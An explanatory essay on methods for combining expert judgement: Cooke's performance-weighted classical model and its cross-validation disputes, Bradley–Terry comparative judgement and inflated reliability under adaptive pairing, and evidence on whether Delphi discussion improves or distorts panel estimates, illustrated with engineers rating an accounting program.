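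The cut-off is harder to justify, because the theory behind the weights requires one but does not specify where to put it. Many organisers try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pool the experts who reach it, and score that pool on the seeds as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves very few experts. In 15 of the 33 panels, a single expert received all the weight when the same weights applied to every question. A common variant adjusts the weights for each question, giving experts less weight where their ranges are wider.

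A firm that has paid six engineers may not like relying on one. Hanea and Nane reply that a weight of zero usually means that other experts have already supplied the same knowledge. That is reasonable for an expert who scored well but added nothing new, though it does not apply to engineer 6.

### The dispute over in-sample tests

Colson and Cooke compared performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the seed questions from all 33 panels. The performance-weighted pool had the higher product of calibration and information in 31 of them. Some advantage was almost guaranteed, because the same seed questions had determined the weights.

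Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the method does on questions that were not used to set the weights. Organisers usually consult experts because the answers to the target questions will not arrive in time, so Clemen used the seed questions. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He compared equal weighting to an index fund, which professional stock-pickers seldom beat.

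Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct, but argued that the procedure is biased against performance weights. If a panel has only a few seed questions, removing one raises the weight of experts who got it wrong and lowers the weight of those who got it right. The new weights therefore favour a bad prediction for the removed question, and this happens with every seed question.

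Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, the other at 20%, and half the tosses come out heads. Both experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool puts heads at 50%. If one tail is removed to test the pool, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining tosses, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the pool's probability for heads to 32%. When each of ten tosses is removed and predicted in turn, the likelihood of the observed results falls to about a hundredth of what the original pool gave them. The example uses simpler weights than the classical model, but the mechanism is similar.

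Cooke preferred to split the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and test them on the other. Thirteen studies had enough seeds for this. Each half could serve as the test, so there were 26 comparisons, and performance weights won 20. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012. The binomial formula gives about 0.005 for 20 or more wins in 26, and even that figure assumes the two halves of a study are independent. Some of the wins were also tiny. In one, both pools were so badly calibrated that they scored 0.000156 and 0.000154. Cooke's objection to Clemen's test is sound, but 13 studies were weak evidence for the method.

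Clemen also asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their honest beliefs on each question. They do so only in the long run, over many seeds. With ten seeds, an engineer who expected to catch every answer, like engineer 3, could raise the calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately getting two answers wrong, one too high and one too low. Rules that score each question separately can remove this incentive, but Cooke rejects them for weighting experts. His example has two forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives the same spread of probabilities, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard question-by-question rule gives a better score to the second forecaster, whom Cooke considers wildly inaccurate. Yet the second forecaster's probabilities separate rainy days from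 dry ones perfectly, so they would be a reliable guide to when to take an umbrella. The two sides disagree about what makes an expert good, and more data would not settle it.

### Cross-validation on the 33 panels

Colson and Cooke later ran a much larger test, on 33 panels. They set the weights on 80% of each panel's seeds and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a panel with ten seeds). Performance weights had the better average result in 26 of them, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

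On the seeds used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pool's product of calibration and information was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted pool, but on held-out seeds it was only about 1.4 times. One panel, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, did worse with performance weights than with equal weights, however many seeds were used to set them. The panels that gained most tended to have a very well-calibrated best expert. About a fifth of the panels had nobody with a calibration score above 0.05, so testing could not have found a good expert on them.

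The gain also came entirely from narrower ranges. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights won in 42. But performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out seed questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. They made up for this with higher information scores, and doubling that score roughly halves the width of the 90% range. Two or three held-out questions can reveal little about calibration, so the narrower ranges strongly influence which weighting wins. A firm that an overrun would ruin might reasonably keep the wider range from equal weights.

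Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 of the older studies, but no significant difference when they later analyzed 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng also removed one seed at a time, and that some of their figures do not match those from Cooke's software.

For someone who only wants a single best estimate, pooling the experts' distributions matters more than how they are weighted. Cooke and colleagues compared predictions on about 570 seed questions. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. These ratios imply that equal weights had an error only about 1.13 times that of performance weights, on the same seed questions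 used to set the performance weights. Organisers could therefore get most of the improvement by asking experts for percentiles and weighting them equally, without testing them.

### Shuffling the experts

Equal weights would make sense if the differences between experts were noise. An engineer might score badly because of a distraction or an unlucky choice of seed questions, then do well on the next ten. Cooke and colleagues tested this idea by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among a panel's experts, so that a "scrambled" expert might have one engineer's answer to the first question and another's to the second. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones.

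By chance alone, the real panel's average calibration score would have landed in the top 5% of its scrambled versions for two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so for 20. The test also suggests that about a fifth of the panels may have had interchangeable experts. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, repeated the test on 58 panels with similar results.

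Cooke and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence against equal weighting. Experts can differ in skill while ten questions are too few to measure the difference well, and badly estimated weights can do worse than equal ones. For this reason, economic forecasters have often found that a simple average beats weights estimated from past errors. The shuffle also cannot distinguish a poor judge from a good one who was tired all afternoon, since both will do badly across the whole set. But if the experts answer the target questions in the same session, it makes sense to give the tired one less weight too.

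### Few seeds, unstable weights and cost

One seed can decide whether an expert gets any weight. Three of the ten jobs took longer than Engineer 4's 95th percentile. If one of them had finished slightly sooner and fallen inside the range, the counts would have been 2, 2, 4 and 2. The calibration score would have risen from 0.014 to 0.075, and the engineer's weight from zero to about 10%.

Weights on real panels can vary much more. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for every combination of 13 seeds, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight in at least one combination. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot show that one particular set of weights is right.

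Supporters answer that ten seeds are enough to reveal large differences between experts, and that such differences are common. Cooke describes ten as a compromise that avoids overburdening the experts. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. They also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten seeds, which is another reason to ignore small gaps in the scores. A firm can at least recompute the weights with each seed left out in turn and see whether its answer changes. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers might use equal weights if performance weights do better in-sample but worse in cross-validation.

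The test also takes time and skilled staff. Cooke and colleagues consider the time a smaller obstacle than the shortage of analysts who can run such a study and explain it to clients. They say most of the work is writing clear questions, which any panel should do anyway. Video calls make the interviews cheaper, but Colson and Cooke note that experts did worse on a large set of panels that the World Health Organization ran remotely, possibly because they were remote.

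The method also needs questions with numerical answers that somebody will eventually know, which makes it hard to apply to judgements of quality. Even when the experts are estimating hours of work, testing them may not be worthwhile. If each seed took an engineer one hour to study, six engineers would spend 60 hours on the ten seeds, more than the 55 hours that adding the second currency to version B is expected to take. The test makes more sense if the firm will use the same weights for many estimates, such as a dozen possible changes to each of the four versions.

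## Asking experts only which of two pieces is better

For judgements of quality, where the classical model is hard to apply, supporters of pairwise comparison would ask experts for choices instead of scores. They would show an engineer two versions of the accounting program, ask which is better built, and repeat this with other pairs and engineers until they had enough choices to rank the versions.

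The main advantage is that harsh and lenient engineers don't need a common scale. Pollitt explains in *Let's stop marking exams* (2004) that the judge's personal standard "cancels out" in a comparison. But only differences in severity cancel. Engineers may still choose differently if one cares most about readable code and another about error handling.

Pollitt, who worked for a Cambridge exam board, also doubts that anyone judges work on its own. He follows the psychologist Donald Laming, who holds that every judgement is a comparison. A marker who gives an essay 7 out of 10 is comparing it with other essays from memory, and each marker remembers different ones. It is simpler to show the marker two essays and ask which is better.

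Some experimental evidence suggests that people compare more accurately than they score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Some workers answered with numbers, while others saw the questions in pairs and chose the larger answer. To compare the groups, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive numbers was higher. For distances between cities, workers who gave numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for those who compared. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. It also took less time, partly because a pair needs one answer instead of two.

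These workers were not experts, and most of the tasks had true answers. The task closest to judging quality was rating advertising taglines, where the researchers could measure only how often people disagreed. That task also showed the smallest difference between the two methods, with 31% disagreement for scores and 29% for comparisons. Unlike a score, a comparison also does not show how much better the chosen piece is. Shah and his co-authors therefore recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers, but the firm cannot do this for quality because it has no known answers.

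Finally, the engineers don't have to define quality before they start. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes design teachers who were frustrated that excellent projects didn't match the exam board's criteria. Pollitt describes a similar problem in grading meetings, where examiners found that some scripts with enough marks for an A did not deserve one, while some with fewer marks did.

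The drawback is that nobody knows which features the judges based their choices on. In an early study, Pollitt and a colleague asked judges to describe the differences they saw. Untrained judges noticed only some features of the work, and which ones they noticed depended on its quality. Engineers might likewise compare two poor programs by how often they crash, and two good ones by how easy they are to read. The resulting scale would then measure different things at the top and the bottom.

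### From handwriting samples to school essays

Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions will not always choose the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this inconsistency to build a scale. He supposed that the impression a sample makes varies around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at the time. The choice will then change often if the samples are close in quality and hardly ever if they are far apart, so how often one sample is chosen over the other shows how far apart they are.

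In the simplest version of his law, the impressions of every sample follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between two samples is then √2 × z, where z is the point on the standard normal curve with the observed proportion of wins below it. If A beats B in four of six comparisons, z is 0.43 and the distance is 0.61 in units of that spread.

Thurstone began with one observer who compares each pair many times. He thought the law could also cover a group in which each person judges each pair once, as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. A panel of six engineers would be split in this way if three of them strongly disliked long functions.

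The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a similar model for chess tournaments at about the same time, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes this history and notes that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually give very similar results. Most people now use Bradley–Terry, which has a simpler formula.

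By 2004 Pollitt and his colleagues had spent more than ten years using comparisons on exams, from school mathematics papers to interviews in spoken English, mostly to check whether different exams held the same standard. Many examiners doubted that they could compare whole scripts, but nearly all produced consistent results. In one early trial, six judges shared 20 paper portfolios around a table and kept having to wait for one another. The method remained a research tool until the web made it easy to send the same script to several judges. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company has used the method on nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017 and now lets schools give some of the judging to AI models.

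### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each piece of work a strength, written π, which is a positive number. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, the odds that judges choose A should be 2 to 1, the ratio of the strengths, which means they choose A two times out of three. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they are 4 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 80%. (Thurstone's model gives 80.6%.) Hamilton and his co-authors show that the Bradley–Terry model is the only one that gives each piece a single strength and makes odds multiply in this way.

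The four versions of the accounting program make six pairs, so if each engineer judges every pair once, the firm has 36 choices. Suppose they come out like this:

| Pair | Engineers who chose the first | Number the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4 of 6 | 3.9 |
| A or C | 5 of 6 | 4.8 |
| A or D | 5 of 6 | 5.3 |
| B or C | 4 of 6 | 4.1 |
| B or D | 5 of 6 | 4.8 |
| C or D | 4 of 6 | 3.9 |

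A beat B four times out of six, and B beat C equally often, so A should beat C 80% of the time, or in 4.8 comparisons out of six. A won five. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls his unit "frankly subjective" but points out that the method still allows checks of this kind. The check is weak with six engineers, because A would win three or fewer of the six comparisons with C about 10% of the time even if its true win rate were 80%.

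To fit the model, the firm looks for the strengths that make the 36 observed choices most probable. No formula gives them directly, so a computer starts with a guess and improves it. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets out Zermelo's original rule for updating each strength:

new strength = wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons with that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength))

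If every version starts with a strength of 1, A's 14 wins give it a new strength of 14 / (6/2 + 6/2 + 6/2) = 1.56. The other three become 1.22, 0.78 and 0.44. The computer repeats the calculation with these values until they stop changing. Newman's own rule gives the same answer, and in a test with 1,000 simulated players it took 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for this one. For four programs, either is quick enough. Multiplying every strength by the same number changes none of the probabilities, so people usually rescale the strengths to have a geometric mean of 1.

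| Version | Wins out of 18 | Strength | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2.73 | 1675 |
| B | 11 | 1.47 | 1567 |
| C | 7 | 0.68 | 1433 |
| D | 4 | 0.37 | 1325 |

The last column uses the Elo scale from chess, which also appears on many leaderboards of AI models. To get a rating, the firm takes the logarithm of the strength to base 10, multiplies it by 400 and adds any convenient starting number, here 1500. The chance that A beats B is then:

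P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that the Elo and Bradley–Terry models are very close mathematically. Elo's system adds a simple way to update ratings after each game, which suits chess players because their skill changes. The four programs stay the same throughout the study, so the firm can fit all 36 choices at once.

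Ratings like these are less precise than they look. A leads B by 108 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 115 points, so a 95% range runs from B being 117 points ahead to A being 333 points ahead. Only the 350-point gap between A and D is clearly more than chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 36 choices as independent. An engineer who has read all four versions probably has a ranking in mind, and the six choices mostly repeat it. Pollitt suggested using teachers' rankings of their pupils as an easy source of comparisons, but said nobody had yet worked out the right standard errors for them.

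### Ties, clean sweeps and cycles

Thurstone did not allow judges to call two pieces equal. If the firm does allow it, the simplest rule is to count a tie as half a win for each version. But then six ties look the same as a 3–3 split, although in one case the engineers agree that there is no difference and in the other they disagree about which version is better. Newman prefers a model by Roger Davidson, which has an extra parameter ν for how often ties occur:

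P(tie) = 2ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + 2ν√(π_A π_B))

Ties are most likely when the versions are equally strong, and if ν is 0.5, a third of such comparisons end in one.

A version that wins every comparison causes a different problem. If all six engineers preferred A to each of the others, a higher strength for A would always fit their choices better, so the best estimate would be infinite. Newman's remedy is to add two imaginary comparisons for each version against an average opponent, one won and one lost, which pulls every rating towards the middle. But Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that the most common correction can seriously bias the estimates when organisers choose pairs based on earlier results.

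No such correction will help if the engineers' preferences are circular. Suppose they care about readability, error handling and speed. From best to worst, the versions rank A, B, C on readability, B, C, A on error handling, and C, A, B on speed. An engineer who picks whichever version is better on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The engineer applies the same rule each time, but no single scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

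Suppose each of these preferences wins 5–1. All three versions then have six wins from twelve comparisons, so the model gives them equal strength and predicts a 3–3 split for every pair. The firm would conclude that the engineers saw no difference between the versions, even though they clearly preferred one version in each pair. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, warns that forcing such preferences into a Bradley–Terry or Davidson model can produce unstable or distorted rankings.

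Some circles are only noise. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 4 to 1 for A over C, then about 18% of engineers who judge the three pairs independently will choose in a circle. Under the model, half of these circles should run in each direction. If nearly all run the same way, the versions probably differ on several qualities that the firm should look at separately.

The fitted model also shows which individual choices are surprising. It gives D only a 12% chance of beating A, yet one of the six engineers preferred D. Pollitt would use such results to find careless judges and pieces that are hard to judge. But the engineer who chose D may be the one who noticed that A loses a payment, and the other five can't learn that from the choice alone. The firm should ask for a sentence of explanation with each choice, as it would in a Delphi panel.

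### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

With n pieces of work there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four versions make six, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Judges don't have to see every pair, because the model can infer how A compares with D from their results against B and C. Pollitt thought about 25 comparisons for each piece would always be enough for a simple ranking. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022), a later simulation study, recommends 41, although the figure depends partly on how many pieces there are and how much they differ. Each version in the firm's study has only 18. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 20 programs would need 250 comparisons by Pollitt's figure and 410 by the 2022 figure.

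Even 250 comparisons are a lot when the work takes a day to read. *Comparative Judgement*, an account by the English exam board AQA, calls the method too expensive to use on a large scale. Organisers therefore try to choose the most useful pairs. If A is obviously better than D, an engineer's comparison of them adds almost no information. The information from a comparison is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first piece wins. It is highest when the two pieces are evenly matched, and falls to 64% of that maximum at odds of 4 to 1 and 36% at 9 to 1.

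Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to find close matches. Kimbell describes a project at Goldsmiths, a London university, that used it on 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. The first round paired portfolios at random. For the next three, the software matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimated each portfolio's strength and tried to pair portfolios so that one was about twice as likely to win as the other. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

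This figure is a scale separation reliability, which is meant to measure how much of the variation in the estimated ratings comes from real differences between the pieces. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive pairing and found that it can greatly inflate the statistic, producing values above 0.8 even from random data.

For example, suppose there are 16 equally good essays and the judges in effect toss a coin. After two rounds, four essays will have two wins by luck. Random pairing would soon match these four with essays that have lost, and they would win only half the time, which would show that they are no better. Adaptive pairing matches them with one another, so two of them must win again. After four rounds, one essay has four wins, the later ones against opponents that also look strong, and another has four losses. The software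 seldom compares the top essays with the bottom ones, so the mistake is rarely corrected. The estimates spread out, and the reliability statistic is calculated as if the spread reflected real differences in quality.

A better test is to have two separate panels judge the same work and compare their rankings. Kimbell reports that when two panels ranked essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, the reliability statistic was 0.95 but the panels' results correlated at only 0.64. If the statistic had been right, the correlation would also have been about 0.95. Adaptive pairing did much better in two studies of mathematics work, where the statistic was around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

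The software's developers then ran their own simulations and recommended less closely matched pairs, with a gap of at least 1.5 on the natural-log scale (odds of about 4.5 to 1). Bramley agreed that this was sensible, provided that each piece goes through at least 15 rounds before anyone trusts the reliability figure. But he also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. At those odds, a comparison gives only about 60% as much information as an even match, so adaptive pairing loses much of its original advantage. Random pairing takes more rounds, but its reliability figure is much easier to trust. With four versions, the firm can avoid the question by having every engineer judge all six pairs.

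### Adding work of a known standard

The firm still cannot learn from the fitted ratings whether even the best of the four programs is good enough to use. The firm chose 1500 as the average rating, so the average would be 1500 even if all four programs lost invoices.

Comparisons alone make no use of experts' sense of what is good enough. One reader of No More Marking's article objected that someone who has read for years can recognise good writing without a second piece to compare it with. The firm could ask its engineers, as a separate question, whether they would accept each version, but then the results would again depend on how harsh or lenient each judge is.

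Pollitt's solution is to mix in a few scripts from an earlier exam whose standard is already known. The firm could do the same with an older program, R, which only just met its standard when the firm accepted it and has caused no serious trouble since. Each engineer compares R with all four versions, which adds 24 choices. Suppose R beats A by 4–2, B and C by 5–1 each, and D by 6–0. If the firm fits all 60 choices together and fixes R at 1500, the ratings become:

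| Program | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1500 | 1366 | 1249 | 1131 | 998 |

Version A, which clearly won before, is now 134 points below the weakest program the firm has been willing to use. The standard error of that gap is about 112 points. Pollitt would collect more comparisons for any piece within one standard error of a boundary, and A is just outside that limit. This rule makes it easy to reject work, since a gap of this size could still be chance. The firm would do well to have more engineers compare A with R before rejecting it.

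The choice of reference matters because an error in its supposed standard moves the pass line for every version. If R has run smoothly only because nobody has tried to change it, it is a poor standard for code that is easy to maintain. Pollitt recommends using several references of different quality. Judges may also favour work they recognise, so the firm should not tell the engineers which program is R. Pollitt and a colleague looked for a similar bias among examiners comparing scripts from their own exam board with those from others, and concluded that it can always be detected unless all the judges share it equally. If all six engineers dislike old-fashioned code, R will lose comparisons it should have won and the four new versions will look better than they are.

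References can also make adaptive pairing safer. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) found that choosing opponents for new work from a reference set gives high and correct reliability values with fewer comparisons. This makes sense if earlier judgements have fixed the references' positions, because a new essay with a few lucky wins then can't push its opponents up the scale.

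Exam boards already use comparisons to carry a standard from one year to the next. AQA had judges compare scripts from two sittings of an English exam and confirmed that the grade boundaries were at similar standards. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), by researchers at England's exam regulator, explains that the usual statistical methods need the two tests to share questions or candidates, which is not always possible. For AI work, judges can compare a model's output with a professional's attempt at the same task, as in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A model that often wins has at least reached that professional's standard, but the client still has to decide whether that standard is high enough.

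## Whether discussion corrects experts' biases or spreads them

If one engineer on a Delphi panel reports that version A loses a payment, the others can check this and change their answers. But they may also change their answers because they dislike being the odd one out, or because another panelist's number has influenced their own. Delphi's supporters think feedback mostly spreads evidence, while critics think it mostly produces conformity and that organisers then mistake the agreement for accuracy.

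### Errors that do not average out

Averaging works because judges' mistakes partly cancel, and they cancel less if judges tend to make the same ones. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average of n judges is then:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This comes from adding the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the total by n². If the six engineers' errors are uncorrelated, their average has a sixth of one engineer's error variance. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average has 0.3 + 0.7/6, or 42%, of that variance, about the same as for 2.4 engineers with uncorrelated errors. Adding six more engineers would only reduce this to 36%, and it would stay above 30% however many were added.

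Discussion can change both parts of the formula. Evidence makes each engineer's errors smaller, while conformity makes the errors more alike. The table sets one engineer's error variance before discussion at 100:

| Effect of the discussion | One engineer's error variance | Correlation | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.3 | 42 |
| New evidence halves everyone's error variance | 50 | 0.3 | 21 |
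| Everyone moves halfway to the group average | 56 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Five engineers move halfway to the sixth | 65 for the five, 100 for the sixth | 0.73 to 0.81 | 56 |

When experts move towards the group average, their upward and downward moves cancel, so the average stays the same but the panel looks more certain than it should. Moving towards one person instead makes the average worse, because that person's opinion now makes up 58% of it. Yet the five who moved are each more accurate than before, since a mixture of two opinions is usually more accurate than one. An experiment that checks only whether individuals improve can therefore miss that the panel got worse.

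The standard deviation of the scores halves whether the engineers move towards the group average or towards one colleague, so it doesn't help to tell these cases apart.

The formula leaves out any bias that stays the same across questions, such as every engineer giving ten extra points to neat-looking programs.

### Early tests of Delphi, and Sackman's attack

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, sought "the most reliable opinion consensus" on atomic bombing from seven experts. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360. No such bombing has happened, so nobody has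 been able to check whether the narrower range was right.

This kind of narrowing is normal. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions converged strongly in most of RAND's experiments. To test whether they converged on the truth, RAND asked students factual questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that anonymous feedback improved the accuracy of the group's answer more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to reduce it. But students guessing at almanac facts have little private knowledge to exchange. The six engineers have each tested different parts of version B, so feedback should help them more.

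Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies comparing Delphi groups with "statistical groups", in which organisers average the answers of people who never interact. Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Twelve wins to two would be very unlikely if Delphi and statistical groups were equally good, but the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group.

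The studies are also hard to apply to a new panel. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, points out that there were few validation studies and that they often left out important details of their methods. Answers can improve in a later round because experts learn from the reasons or numbers they see, but experts may also do better just because it is their second try. To separate the effect of feedback from that of a second try, an organiser would need a group that answers twice without feedback.

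The harshest attack on Delphi came from within RAND, in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged the method by the standards of experimental psychology and called it "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". Sackman objected to how organisers chose experts and designed questions, and wanted rigorous questionnaires and experiments instead. He also thought experts' answers were often no different from lay people's, and that the feedback amounted to group pressure.

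Two replies to Sackman appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected that Sackman was blaming the method for the way people had used it. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, since Delphi was meant to help people deliberate, not to measure anything. I think both sides have a case, depending on what the organisers want.

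To rely on a score of 61, the firm needs the evidence that Sackman asked for, but Coates's defence is enough if the firm only wants a list of possible faults to check.

### Who changes their mind

Feedback can improve a panel's judgments even without new evidence, if the less accurate members change their answers more than the others do. Delphi researchers often explain the method's success this way, arguing that people who know the answer keep it while those who were guessing move towards the group.

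Suppose the six engineers estimate how long an earlier job took, and the log, which they can't see, shows 60 hours:

| | Estimates in hours | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 24, 30, 50, 58, 65 | 40 |
| The three lowest move up | 42, 45, 48, 50, 58, 65 | 49 |
| The three highest move down | 20, 24, 30, 35, 38, 43 | 32.5 |

Estimates end up 23 hours apart in both cases, but the median moves towards the truth in one and away from it in the other. The direction depends on whether the engineers who are wrong know that they are less sure, because an overconfident optimist may be the slowest to change their estimate.

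Discussion may also bias experts towards optimism. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, found that groups who discussed how long a task would take became more optimistic because they focused on their plans for finishing it. An organiser could counter this by asking each engineer to write down what might go wrong before anyone sees an estimate.

Studies of peer review give mixed evidence on conformity. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. Those made-up scores contained no information about the work. The reviewers weren't necessarily weak-willed, since they thought colleagues had read the same work and disagreed. But they were still wrong to change their scores, and a real colleague who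 had misread the work could have misled them in the same way.

A randomised trial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. The trial varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion, so it tested only the first speaker's influence, not other kinds of conformity. At another conference, ACL 2018, a reviewer's final score depended largely on their initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, and only marginally on the authors' replies. This pattern could come from conformity or from reviewers learning from each other's comments.

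### The repliCATS panels

Better evidence comes from repliCATS, a project led from the University of Melbourne that uses the IDEA protocol to predict whether published social science findings will replicate. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that the project's groups assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a trial in which five groups of five people, mostly early-career psychologists, judged the same 25 claims. They had about 15 minutes to read each claim and estimate the probability that it would replicate, and about 15 more to discuss it before estimating again. After discussion, 254 estimates were closer to the truth, 121 were further away and 250 hadn't changed. Over all 25 claims, 20 of the 25 participants became more accurate.

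The estimates that improved moved by 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse moved by 11, for a net gain of about three points per estimate. Some individuals would have improved on certain measures just by moving towards their group's average, but if people had done only that, the gains and losses would have cancelled. So the average itself improved slightly.

The final averages were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims, or 84%. Fraser and her co-authors advise caution about this figure because the replication results were already public and most participants worked in the field. The organisers left out ten claims that had been in the news and asked anyone who was sure of a result to stay out of the discussion. But someone who half-remembered a result could still have entered a confident estimate that the rest of the group then saw, so some of the improvement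 may have come from sharing remembered results.

Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, avoided this problem by using claims that nobody had yet tried to replicate. Their participants were either experienced researchers or beginners, nearly all of them undergraduates. The project later obtained 29 replications with enough data to give a clear answer:

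| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of experienced researchers | 69% | 64% |
| Groups of beginners | 59% | 66% |

Beginners changed their estimates more than experienced researchers did, and were more likely to move them in the right direction. This fits the idea that feedback works by getting people who know less to change their estimates. But the gains were small. On average, beginners' estimates ended up about 1.4 percentage points closer to the truth, and experienced researchers' only 0.1.

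Even the better figures are unimpressive. Of the 29 claims, 19 held up, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 66% of the time. A separate team ran a prediction market, where people trade bets on the outcome, and its final prices were right for 69% of the claims. Its starting prices, which depended only on the p-values in the original papers, were right for 76%, a better result than that of the people who discussed the claims.

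The newest test used 37 replications of published papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports that repliCATS classified 68% correctly and a prediction market 73%, with wide, overlapping ranges. The two methods ranked the claims equally well. Given one randomly chosen claim that replicated and one that didn't, each had a 76% chance of giving the first a higher probability. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that only 49% of the 164 papers tested in the wider programme replicated. If the 37 were typical, always predicting replication would have been much less accurate than either method.

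Groups that discuss claims can therefore make useful predictions, but the evidence that discussion itself improves those predictions is modest. Discussion does produce reasons for the predictions, which a market doesn't. In the trial with 25 claims, participants who gave a wider range of reasons made more accurate predictions.

### Anchoring on a number seen first

Anchoring happens when a number or opinion seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it. In the classic experiment, described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65.

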